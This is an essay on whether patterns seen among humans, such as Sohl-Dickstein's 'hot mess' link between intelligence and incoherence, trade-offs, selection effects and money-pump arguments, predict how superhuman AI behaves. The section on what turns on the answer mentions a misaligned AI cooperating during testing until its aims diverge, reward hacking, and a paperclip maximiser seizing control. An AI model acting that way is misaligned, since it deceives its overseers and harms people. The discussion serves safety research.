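# Whether superhuman AI would follow patterns seen within the human range of intelligence

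## What the question is and the terms it needs

People often predict how a superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) would behave from what they know about humans and animals. For example, some argue that clever people are often scattered, starting more than they finish and getting in the way of their own plans, so a machine far cleverer than any person would be even more scattered. Others argue that a machine genius would not rule the world because human geniuses do not, or that a hugely gifted machine must have some large weakness because every mental gift comes with a drawback. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, debate these predictions because the dangers they prepare for depend on which ones are correct.

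The prediction that superhuman machines will be scattered has three parts: a pattern (cleverness goes with disorder), the range in which people saw it (human beings, from the least to the most able), and a target outside that range (a machine abler than all of them). Going from the range to the target is an extrapolation, and a problem with any of the three parts could make it fail. The pattern may never have existed, since people may remember a brilliant professor who forgets her own lectures and overlook a brilliant accountant who files on time. The range may be narrower than it looks, because most of the people anyone knows are near the middle of it. The target is not human as well as being more able, so the pattern could hold at higher ability and still fail because the machine works differently.

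Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, stated the prediction more carefully in a 2023 essay. His "hot mess" hypothesis is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be, and he looked for this trend in animals, organisations and AI models as well as in people. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub describes the reasoning as an extrapolation in which Sohl-Dickstein's friends rate 60 existing entities, and he extends the trend in their ratings to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In Jakub's summary, the conclusion is that such systems probably will not be maximally coherent, which is a much weaker claim than that they will be a mess.

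### Intelligence and the human range

The people in this dispute use "intelligence" in two senses. One is a capacity that shows up in tests, such as solving puzzles, spotting patterns and answering hard questions. The other is success at reaching goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the standard wording of the goal-based sense: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of such definitions, notes that they had collected and examined more than 70 others. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they explain that many of these treat intelligence as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at some objective, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when objectives and environments change.

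Even present-day machines can be intelligent in one of the two senses without being equally intelligent in the other. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't show they cope with the world as well as an average person does. A good test score may go along with wider abilities in humans, but that link is itself a pattern observed in one species.

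The prediction about scattered machines depends heavily on which sense of "intelligence" is used. In the goal-based sense, an agent that keeps undoing its own work is less intelligent by definition, because it reaches fewer goals. This sense already includes some coherence, so it is hard to describe a machine that is both vastly more intelligent and hopelessly disordered. In the capacity sense, a mind could have enormous powers and waste most of them. Sohl-Dickstein chose something close to the capacity sense when he asked his raters to ignore, as far as they could, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. Several of his critics prefer the goal-based sense. One commenter in the online discussion of his essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought "capability" was a better word for what matters, meaning how good an entity is at going out into the world and getting more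 of what it wants. The commenter added that AI companies are in practice working to improve this ability. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether "smarter machines are less coherent", because one means capacity and the other means results.

The human range is the span of ability from the least to the most able humans on a given task. Superhuman means better than the best humans, but being superhuman at one skill is very different from being superhuman at nearly all of them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman only at arithmetic. Most of the famous definitions concern the broad case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest man in every intellectual activity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined superintelligence as performance greatly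 above the human level in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher standard for superintelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as at least median human performance across a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming groups of thousands of human experts who work together for years.

The distance between these bars matters for extrapolation. A system slightly better than the best human is just outside the range of the data, while one that outdoes thousands of experts is far outside it. A pattern that holds for the first may be no evidence about the second.

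### Coherence and focus

Coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions and aims are consistent with one another. A man who saves all year for a house and gambles the savings away every December is incoherent in this sense, however clever he is.

A stricter version of the idea comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and a perfectly coherent agent always does whatever it expects to score highest. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that no physical thing can do this, since the calculations are intractable. She calls everything that pushes towards goals without being a true maximiser a "pseudo-agent", humans included, and places pseudo-agents along a rough spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also works the windows is further along. A system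 that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees, is much further along. She also doubts that a single spectrum is enough, because how consistently an agent weighs its options may be separate from its tendency to make itself more consistent.

The thermostat shows that "coherence" can mean different things. Grace puts it at the far end from the ideal maximiser, while Sohl-Dickstein's chart puts it among things that are unintelligent and extremely coherent. Both placements make sense. A thermostat has no inner conflict because none of its actions work against each other, but it also misses every opportunity to keep the room warm outside its one reflex. Anyone who claims that coherence falls as intelligence rises has to say whether coherence means freedom from inner conflict or the range of opportunities a system uses to pursue an aim.

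Coherence can also be relative or absolute. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with the best it could do with those same parts. Absolute coherence is how much action it can coordinate towards an end. Sohl-Dickstein allows that the two can move in opposite directions when he describes effective capability as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. In an invented example, an agent with 10 units of capability that coordinates 90 per cent of them applies 9 to its aim, while an agent with 100 units that coordinates only 40 per cent applies 40. The second agent is much less coherent in relative terms but more than four times as effective. Similarly, a large company wastes effort in ways a three-person workshop never would, but still builds things the workshop cannot.

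Focus means keeping attention and effort on one task despite competing ones, which is narrower than coherence. In everyday speech people treat the two as one virtue, and "scattered" can mean a lack of either. But they can conflict, because attention given to a task is not available for checking whether the task still fits one's other aims. A mathematician who works on a proof for three weeks without checking her other commitments may finish it but miss a grant deadline and her sister's wedding, both of which mattered more to her than the proof. Her focus, though excellent, made her conduct incoherent. Someone who stopped every hour to review all her commitments would avoid this, but would probably never finish a proof.

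How far the competition extends beyond humans depends on what causes it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list several well-known limits of human thought, including a very small working memory and an inability to multitask when tasks demand deliberation. If the mathematician's trouble comes from having one narrow stream of attention, a machine that can run many streams could give one to the proof and another to the calendar. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay similarly expected a superintelligent system to have spare capacity for several trains of thought, each of which would look highly coherent from outside. The commenter thought the system as a whole would be more varied and exploratory than any one of them. The competition also doesn't arise in the same way for an agent with a single aim, since it has no other aims to neglect, but the agent could still keep working on a sub-task that had stopped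 serving that aim.

### The patterns, and three views of them

Three human-range patterns (regularities observed among humans) come up in these arguments besides the claimed link between intelligence and incoherence. People believe in mental trade-offs, in which more of one ability means less of another, and infer that an AI's strengths must come with matching weaknesses. They also observe that the cleverest people do not hold the most power, and infer that superior intelligence would not give an AI control over the world. Finally, people who are good at one mental test tend to be good at others, a tendency psychologists summarise with a statistical general factor, *g*. Some therefore expect a machine that is superhuman at mathematics to be superhuman at persuasion or strategy soon afterwards.

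Optimists and pessimists about AI both use extrapolation. Grace notes that introductions to AI risk often begin with the claim that humanity triumphed over other species because it is more intelligent, and conclude that something more intelligent still would triumph over humanity. She replies that elephants do not rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. The first argument compares species, while hers mostly compares people, and they lead to opposite forecasts.

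Some people, most clearly Sohl-Dickstein, hold that such patterns, whatever their flaws, are the best evidence available. He objects to imagining that one part of a complex system, such as its intelligence, suddenly becomes infinite while everything else stays the same, and then reasoning in words about what would follow. He would rather measure something that exists. He concedes that the trend he reports may break down at some level of intelligence, because sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. There is also a reason to expect some human patterns to carry over to today's AI in particular. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from the human writing used to train them.

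Others think that the patterns come from human biology and the selection that shaped it, and that they don't hold where those causes are missing. A commenter on the hot mess essay argued that hormones keep changing what a person wants while the conscious mind is trying to plan, and that evolution has left this system hard to change. The commenter expected an engineered system to be at least somewhat easier to put in order. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) lists further constraints that shaped human thought, including limited memory, slow processing and dependence on tools and other people, and argues that training a model on internet text does not reproduce them. *From AGI to ASI* warns that intuitions based on human intelligence often fail for advanced AI.

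Anyone who holds this view must explain which human traits are accidents and which any intelligent thing would need. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence available for study. It proposes a test for telling the two kinds of trait apart, but admits that the test is better defended for some traits, such as causal reasoning, than for others, such as having a body. Rejecting the human pattern also does not justify assuming that a superhuman AI would be perfect. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises discussions of self-improving AI that model the end product as omniscient or perfectly rational, when the improvement might stop well short of that.

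A third group denies that intelligence is a single scale that can be extended past humans. Kevin Kelly argued on his site The Technium in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a more careful version of this view, while Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case unconvincing. If "above human" is not one direction, there would be no basis for forecasting that machines will become ever more scattered, or ever more orderly, as they move beyond the human range. The objection would not affect patterns within a single skill, where performance can plainly be better or worse.

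A reader can hold one of these views about some patterns and another about others. For example, one could consistently think that the mathematician's trade-off comes from the human brain and will disappear in machines, that the weak link between brilliance and power comes from how societies work and may well persist, and that general ability has no single scale.

### What turns on the answer

The question matters in practice because it bears on how a superhuman AI with a wrong aim would fail. It might pursue that aim steadily. In the stock example, a machine told to maximise paperclip production works out that overthrowing governments and covering the Earth in factories would help, and does both. Alternatively, it might not pursue any aim for long enough to achieve it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power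 plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down.

Erratic failure can still be terrible, as the reactor shows. Another of Sohl-Dickstein's commenters made the point with amoebas. As Sohl-Dickstein's critics read the survey, an amoeba may well be more coherent than a person, yet people constantly kill amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. On this argument, a small gap in power protects the weaker party, and disorder in the stronger party helps only if it grows fast enough to offset the gap.

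The two pictures call for different precautions. A steady but misdirected AI might cooperate until its aim and human interests diverge, so good behaviour in testing would prove little. Sohl-Dickstein argues that an incoherent AI would show its faults at every stage of development. Hägele and colleagues argue that if capable AI tends towards incoherence, safety researchers should focus relatively more on what training rewards and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimiser. One concern with training is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

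Amodei, in an essay published a month earlier from the same company, also rejects the picture of an AI fixed on one narrow goal. But he leans the other way on the trend, expecting long-term coherence to increase with capability because longer tasks require it. He fears that some of the strange behaviours AI systems pick up will then be focused and persistent as well as destructive. Sohl-Dickstein says he would move towards the same fear if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

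## When a pattern can be carried beyond the range where it was seen

If a child grows a steady six centimetres a year between the ages of five and twelve, extending that pattern to the age of forty predicts an adult more than three metres tall. The prediction fails because height comes from growth plates, layers of cartilage near the ends of the long bones, which harden into bone after puberty. Extrapolation succeeded for gravity, even though it went much further beyond the data. Physicists measured how gravity acts on objects falling near the ground, and the same law worked for the Moon, some 380,000 kilometres away, because the same force acts there.

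These cases suggest that a pattern continues for as long as the mechanism that produces it does. This applies even if nobody can state the mechanism. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century, though no theory fixed that rate in advance, because chipmakers kept finding ways to shrink components and kept having reasons to pay for them. Someone who doesn't know the mechanism behind a trend can still reasonably expect it to continue just past the edge of the data. That expectation becomes less reliable farther out, where a superhuman AI might be, because the unknown mechanism has more chances to fail.

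It is also hard to tell what mechanism produces a pattern in human minds. A negative correlation between two abilities can come from a limit within each person or from how the people studied were selected. Only a limit within each person gives a reason to expect the same trade-off in a machine, and only if the machine has that limit too.

### Trade-offs from a shared budget

Rich people tend to own both larger houses and better cars than poor people, even though the more anyone spends on a house, the less they have left for a car. Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why animals that lay many eggs often do well in other respects too. Van Noordwijk and de Jong set it out in 1986 in what biologists now call the Y-model, named for the way a single supply of resources forks into two uses. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* states that, under this model, a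 trade-off shows up between individuals only when they differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have to divide.

Suppose each agent has a total T of some mental resource. It spends a share B on focus and the rest on the checking that coherence needs, so the two amounts are BT and (1 − B)T. Their covariance is positive if agents that spend more than average on one tend to spend more than average on the other, and negative if they tend to spend less than average on the other.

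The calculation is short if T and B are independent, so that an agent's total tells nothing about how it splits that total. Write m for the average of B and M for the average of T. Var stands for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the typical distance from the average. The average of the product of the two amounts is [m(1 − m) − Var(B)] × [M² + Var(T)], and the product of their separate averages is m(1 − m)M². Subtracting the second from the first gives the covariance:

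m(1 − m) · Var(T) − Var(B) · (M² + Var(T))

Differences in the total increase the first term and make the two amounts rise together, while differences in the split increase the second term and make one amount rise as the other falls. In an invented example, the split averages half and half with an SD of 0.1, and the total averages 100. Whether the two amounts rise together then depends on how much the totals differ.

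| SD of the total | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −94 | −0.88 |
| 15 | −46 | −0.29 |
| 20 | −4 | −0.02 |
| 50 | +500 | +0.67 |

Suppose each agent divides a total between coherence and focus, so that it loses a unit of coherence for every unit it moves to focus. Comparing agents shows a strong trade-off when their totals are nearly equal, but not when the totals differ widely, even though each agent still faces the same trade-off. In this example, the standard deviation of the share given to focus is a fifth of its average. The correlation between coherence and focus across agents therefore changes from negative to positive when the standard deviation of the total is also about a fifth of its average.

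It is unclear which row fits human brains, because nobody has measured T or settled what it would consist of. The psychologist David Wechsler estimated in 1935 that, on abilities with natural units, the best person in a thousand often exceeds the worst by a factor of only two or three. If totals vary that much and follow a bell curve, their SD is about 11 to 17 per cent of the average, which is near the second row. So people could well show a trade-off that comes from a shared budget, provided their splits vary as much as the invented SD of 0.1. If the SD of the split is 0.03 instead, the same spread of totals gives a strongly positive correlation. The general factor *g* fits the smaller SD better, or else fits the absence of any common budget for the abilities that tests measure.

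AI systems differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they use, which puts them well below the bottom row. If one system has a total of 100 and splits it evenly, and another has 10,000 and gives 90 per cent to focus, the second is far more lopsided but still has 1,000 units for coherence, against the first one's 50. A comparison across such systems would show focus and coherence rising together even if each system had to trade one against the other, as a person does. This assumes that computation is the limit. If the limit were something that doesn't grow with computation, perhaps the supply of training tasks that take weeks and involve several conflicting aims, T would hardly differ between systems and the trade-off could reappear.

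The model's assumption that T and B are independent is a weak point. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?* calls it too restrictive to cover how animals actually allocate resources, and it could fail for machines too. Developers might put nearly all extra computation into focus, since customers pay for finished tasks. Even then, a system with ten times the total would devote less to coherence in absolute terms only if the share fell by more than a factor of ten, for example from 50 per cent to 4. The arithmetic allows this, but anyone who argues from a fixed budget that more capable machines will have less absolute coherence is predicting a drop that large.

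Researchers can find a hidden trade-off by comparing individuals with equal resources. Figs depend on wasps for pollination, and the wasps' young grow inside the fruit, so seeds and wasps compete for the same resources. According to *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects*, the expected trade-off between them appears only after researchers control for how well supplied each fig is. Hidden trade-offs may be common. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis that often found little or no sign of the trade-offs that theory predicts between individuals, and another that found survival positively linked with other traits at the genetic level. Differences in acquired resources could explain these results, but so could weak trade-offs. The equivalent check for AI would compare systems that use the same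 amount of computation but allocate it differently.

### Trade-offs that selection creates

A negative correlation can also appear in a group where nobody faces a trade-off. Suppose brilliance and reliability are unrelated in the population, and both follow bell curves of equal spread. A university adds the two scores together and hires the top tenth. Among its staff, brilliance and reliability will correlate at about −0.71. This happens because the university rejects everyone who is low on both and hires people of middling brilliance only if they are extremely reliable, not because being brilliant makes anyone unreliable.

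The figure comes from the sum and the difference of the two scores, which are independent. Hiring the top tenth cuts the variance of the sum to about 17 per cent of its original value but doesn't change the variance of the difference, so the correlation becomes (0.17 − 1) / (0.17 + 1). If the university hired only the top hundredth, the correlation would be −0.82. Selection can also reverse a real link. If brilliant people were more reliable, with a correlation of +0.5 in the population, the correlation among the top tenth would be about −0.33. The two traits would correlate positively among the staff only if their correlation in the population were above 0.71.

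Statisticians call this collider bias. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) defines a collider as a variable that two others both influence. For example, brilliance and reliability both influence getting hired. Studying only people with a given value of the collider distorts the link between its causes, and can inflate, weaken or reverse it.

Stories about scattered geniuses mostly come from groups selected for achievement, such as professors, founders and famous artists. Many people of ordinary ability are also scattered, but few of them enter these groups, so their stories are rarely told. Sohl-Dickstein's survey has drawn the same objection.

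The decathlon resembles the university example, because athletes win it on total points across ten events. *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance* (2026) estimates that, among elite decathletes, a faster 100 metres goes with a slower 1500 metres. Part of this could be a real limit, since sprinting and distance running place different demands on the body. But a decathlete who is poor at both events rarely reaches the elite, and that alone would lower the correlation between performance in the two. The paper notes that its dataset contains only top performances and that the associations need not be causal.

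A larger dispute of this kind began in December 2025, when *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. Among young and less-than-elite performers, those who do better early generally do better later. But across the highest adult levels, the best had tended to perform worse in their early years than those just below them. Güllich and colleagues took this as evidence that the route to the very top is different. Michel Nivard, a critic, replied that the negative relationship between early and adult performance is "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, 2025).

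Nivard's reply is incomplete. If adult performance were the only filter, and both measures followed bell curves, the positive link would shrink among the elite but would keep its sign. A reversal needs some further cause. Early stars might enter the sample more easily, for instance because academies keep paying for them, or the elite might mix people who got there by quite different routes. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on the same problem, reports simulations and data that follow people in chess and athletics over time. It finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the link between an early predictor and adult success, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. So selection could have produced the pattern that Güllich and colleagues describe, though that doesn't prove it did. Until someone can tell a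 selection effect from a real one, the negative slope is poor evidence that early excellence harms later performance.

A trade-off that selection creates is no basis for predictions about machines, because it doesn't come from a mechanism inside individuals that a machine could share. The same artefact could still appear among AI models. If companies release only the models whose combined scores exceed some threshold, the released models may show a trade-off between two abilities that would disappear if the unreleased models were included.

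### Comparisons between people, within a person and between species

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship across a whole population reverses within the groups that make it up. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a simplified version of an admissions case from the University of California, Berkeley. Overall, 84 per cent of male applicants got in, compared with 78 per cent of female applicants. Yet one faculty admitted 97 per cent of women and 91 per cent of men, and the other admitted 33 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Women did better in both faculties but worse overall because more of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

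The groups can be as small as one person. People who work faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Kievit and colleagues point out a similar reversal, in which people with higher IQs tend to drink more alcohol but drinking doesn't raise anyone's IQ. A pattern between people is certain to hold within each person only if the data are ergodic, which roughly means that each person varies over time in the way that the group varies at one moment. Psychological data rarely meet this strict condition.

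Sohl-Dickstein's trend compares different entities, but the hot mess hypothesis is partly a forecast about what happens to a line of AI systems as its developers make it more capable. Even if smarter people were less coherent than others, that wouldn't show that making a particular mind smarter would make it less coherent.

In world running records, average speed falls with distance along a curve that doesn't describe any individual runner. *World-record envelopes* finds that for individual elite runners, speed falls with distance in something close to a straight line. The records form a curve because different runners, each with a personal balance between sprinting and endurance, hold them at different distances. Some writers have instead attributed the curve to the human body's shift from one way of supplying energy to another as races get longer.

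A correlation can also change sign with age. Kievit and colleagues cite a study of 307 children and adolescents aged 7 to 18, which found no overall correlation between general intelligence and the thickness of the brain's outer layer. Children with a thicker layer scored lower in the youngest group but higher in late childhood, when the correlation was about 0.3. A researcher who studied only the youngest group and extrapolated a few years ahead would have got the direction wrong, even within one species.

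Studies of birds show that both the level of comparison and the range of the data can matter. Theory predicts that raising more chicks should lower a parent's chances of survival. In *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, Winder, Simons and Burke (2025) combined 58 effects from experiments that changed the number of chicks in a nest with 20 effects from unaltered nests. Parents with naturally large clutches survived better than others, but parents whose broods researchers had enlarged survived worse. When Winder and colleagues measured the increase in proportion to the clutch, the two effects were of broadly similar size (+0.385 and −0.270 on a log-odds scale). When they measured it in eggs, neither effect differed clearly from zero. Between species, however, there is a strong trade-off between breeding fast and living long.

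They explain the opposite signs by differences in quality between birds. A healthy bird in a good spot can both lay more eggs and live longer, as in the Y-model, and this hides any harm each egg does to its survival. They also projected how that harm would affect a bird's lifetime success. The effect was negligible over the range that individuals of one species normally cover, and became serious only when they projected reproduction beyond that range, towards levels seen only in other species.

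Someone who had watched only ordinary birds would have concluded that the trade-off didn't exist, and would have been wrong just outside that range. Similarly, if brilliant people turned out to be as coherent as others, that would not show that AI could exceed human ability without losing coherence.

### Narrow samples and extreme scores

Among professional basketball players, height has almost no correlation with performance, and in some studies the correlation is slightly negative. Height still matters in basketball, but short people seldom become professionals, so the sample leaves out most of the differences in height that matter. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, use this example to introduce range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only part of the range. If two traits correlate at 0.5 in the population, and a researcher studies only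 people in the top tenth on one of them, the correlation in the sample drops to about 0.23.

Several popular writers have claimed that intelligence stops helping above some level, which Malcolm Gladwell put at an IQ of about 120. If true, this would suggest that making AI more intelligent than people would bring little benefit. Kell and Wai argue that such claims often rest on samples with too few people at the very top. They point to an American study that has followed children with exceptional test scores at the age of 12 or 13 into middle age. Of those who had scored at least in the top 1 per cent, 24 per cent went on to earn a doctorate, compared with 31 per cent in the top 0.5 per cent and 44 per cent in the top 0.01 per cent. The shares who earned patents were 5, 13 and 15 per cent. However, the middle group was the most likely to have published a research article, and the three groups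 hardly differed in winning grants for medical research. Still, differences in ability clearly continue to matter for some achievements well above the supposed threshold. These results don't directly show what happens above the highest human scores.

The overlap between the top scorers on two correlated traits also shrinks toward the extremes, even when a researcher has data on everybody. If two traits have a correlation of 0.5, which is high by the standards of psychology, about a third of the people in the top tenth on the first trait are also in the top tenth on the second. The share falls to about 13 per cent for the top hundredth and about 5 per cent for the top thousandth. These shares are all far above chance, but the very best on one trait are still mostly different people from the very best on the other, even without any trade-off between the two.

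This bears on a second finding of Güllich and colleagues, that young stars and adult stars are "nearly 90%" different people. In sport, 82 per cent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72 per cent of international seniors had not done so as juniors. Early success may still help predict adult success, because a correlation of 0.5 between junior and senior performance would produce about as little overlap among the top 1 per cent, and international athletes are usually a more select group than that.

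The scattered professor may be another example of this. If intelligence and orderliness correlated at 0.5, a person four standard deviations above average in intelligence would be, on average, two above average in orderliness. Her colleagues would notice that her orderliness is much less remarkable than her intelligence, but she would still be more orderly than about 98% of people.

All of these calculations need a scale that remains meaningful beyond the observed range, but IQ, the usual scale for intelligence, stops being meaningful at the edge of the human range. An IQ score expresses a person's rank among other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 130 means doing better than about 98 per cent of people. The top-ranked of the roughly eight billion people alive would score about 195. Fewer than one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach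 300, so no test could place anyone there by comparison with other people. If a machine beats every human on a test, IQ can't show by how much. A claim such as "at IQ 300, coherence would fall to such-and-such a level" therefore extrapolates to a part of the scale that has no defined meaning.

An older definition of IQ avoided ranks by dividing a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplying by 100. A six-year-old who matched the average eighteen-year-old would score 300. Such a score has a clear meaning only for children, because average test scores stop rising in adulthood, so there is no older age group whose average could match a superhuman machine's performance.

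Some parts of IQ tests have natural units, such as reaction time in milliseconds or the number of digits a person can repeat backwards. These scales extend beyond the human range, but a score there need not indicate intelligence. A few lines of code can repeat a million digits backwards and do nothing else. In people, digit span is informative about intelligence because both draw on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and rearranges information. The code does the task without anything resembling that store, so its score has no link to reasoning.

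### A test for any human-range pattern

Kievit and colleagues advise researchers to name the mechanism they propose, to say whether it works between groups or within individuals, and to test it by intervening. Before extrapolating a pattern to machines, researchers should first ask which mechanism produces it. The pattern of the scattered genius might come from a limit on each person's attention, or only from how people are selected for fame, and in the second case there is nothing to carry over. Plausible mechanisms are easy to invent, so a proposed one should be accepted only if it yields a prediction that holds up. For example, if a fixed budget explains the pattern, the trade-off should be clearer among agents with equal budgets, as it is in figs.

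Even if a pattern has a real mechanism behind it, a machine may not share that mechanism. A limit that comes from having a single narrow stream of attention, for example, applies only to machines that also have one. Other mechanisms are much more general. Any system that decides by gathering unreliable evidence bit by bit will make more errors if it stops sooner, whether it is a person taking a test or a program classifying blurred photographs. This is a good reason to expect some trade-off between speed and accuracy in superhuman systems.

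Even a shared mechanism may have no visible effect if its constraint no longer binds. A brain has to run on the energy its owner can get from food. A data centre's power supply is also limited, but at a very different level. The point at which speed trades off against accuracy can shift too. A system that can gather all the evidence it needs from an easy photograph in a thousandth of a second gains nothing by taking longer. But on a problem hard enough to fill the time available, such as planning a year of experiments by tomorrow morning, hurrying will again make it less accurate.

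## Arguments that coherence rises or falls with intelligence

Several of the mechanisms that might link intelligence with coherence apply to any agent that makes choices, any product that has to sell, or any system with many parts, not only to human brains. If they work at all, they should also work on a superhuman AI, though some would raise its coherence and others would lower it.

### Money pumps

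The usual argument that coherence rises with intelligence starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a scholar in 1955 choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the better title means only slightly lower pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in pay is large.

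She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to swap back to the full professorship. She preferred every contract she took to the one she gave up, yet she ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

She avoids this version if she knows all three offers in advance, because she can see that the second trade would lead to the third and return her to where she began. So she stops after the first trade with the assistant professorship, which she prefers to her original contract.

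Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works on people who plan ahead. Suppose the dean announces that she will get three offers in turn, and that accepting any of them ends the meeting. She can first pay $20 to keep the full professorship, then swap it for the associate professorship, then swap it for the assistant professorship. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship for free. She reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers assistant to full. Refusing the second offer would therefore make her an assistant professor, so she would accept it and become an associate. Refusing the first offer would then make her an associate professor, and she prefers full to associate, so she pays $20 for a position she could have kept for free. If adding the same small sum to every contract doesn't change her preferences, a longer series of offers can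 take more than $1,000,000 from her.

She can escape by reversing one preference, for example by deciding that a full professorship is worth the lower pay. Her preferences then form a ranking from best to worst, and no series of trades she likes can leave her back where she started but poorer. An agent whose preferences meet this condition and a few others acts as if it scored every outcome and maximised the expected score. For most of these conditions, Gustafsson finds a money pump against agents that violate the condition, but for one, continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Roughly, continuity requires that no outcome be so bad that the agent refuses even the smallest risk of it.

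Getting from here to a forecast about AI takes one more step. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a post that disputes the forecast, describes that step: people should not expect to notice failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, because if they could notice them, so could the agent. Presumably the agent would then repair them. But an agent could notice a fault and still be unable or unwilling to fix it, just as people who file their taxes late every year usually know they do and still file late.

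### Why an agent might not repair itself

An agent can avoid being money-pumped without becoming a maximiser. It could refuse any trade that would complete a cycle, though Gustafsson argues that holding to a plan against one's current preferences has its own problems. Agents can also be vulnerable to money pumps if their preferences are incomplete, meaning that they cannot rank some options. Suppose someone cannot rank a job in Lima against a job in Oslo, even if the Oslo job comes with a small bonus. She might trade Oslo with the bonus for Lima, then Lima for Oslo without it, and lose the bonus. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen devised a rule for making a series of choices that protects such agents from money pumps while leaving their preferences incomplete. The paper concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than writers on AI alignment have often assumed.

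Repairing incoherent preferences may also bring little benefit. To run a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, control the goods and want to exploit the agent. Companies run this risk whenever their boards vote. If three directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote because a rival who wanted to harm the company would find it easier to undercut its prices.

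Repairing incoherent preferences also has a drawback by the agent's own standards. Suppose the scholar decides to prefer the full contract to the assistant contract. If she later holds the assistant contract, she will pay to swap it for the full one, which her present preferences rank as worse. An AI that rewrites its own preferences, or trains a successor with more coherent ones, faces the same problem.

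An attempt to repair incoherent preferences can also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, regards bananas and oranges as equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a cycle. If the agent pays a penny for every swap it prefers, it now loses two pence per circuit instead of three. Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones, which slightly overstates it because the agent loses less money, but it is still a money pump. She guesses that repairs like this are rarer than ones that help.

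None of this shows that the pressure towards coherence is zero. Grace (2021) herself defended its existence in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, responding to Rohin Shah's argument that the theorems don't make advanced AI goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent, but will face some pressure to become more so if it is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. Nobody has measured how strong that pressure is, and Grace later objected that a force of unknown strength cannot support a forecast of disaster by any particular date.

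### Tending towards an outcome without maximising it

Grace's main objection is that an agent can reliably bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. She describes a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With the right reflexes, it would keep a house tidy without looking for strange new ways to tidy. It would have no tendency to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes led it to examine itself. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents. An AI that managed Walmart this way would plan and forecast, but it would not invent nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because it would behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable.

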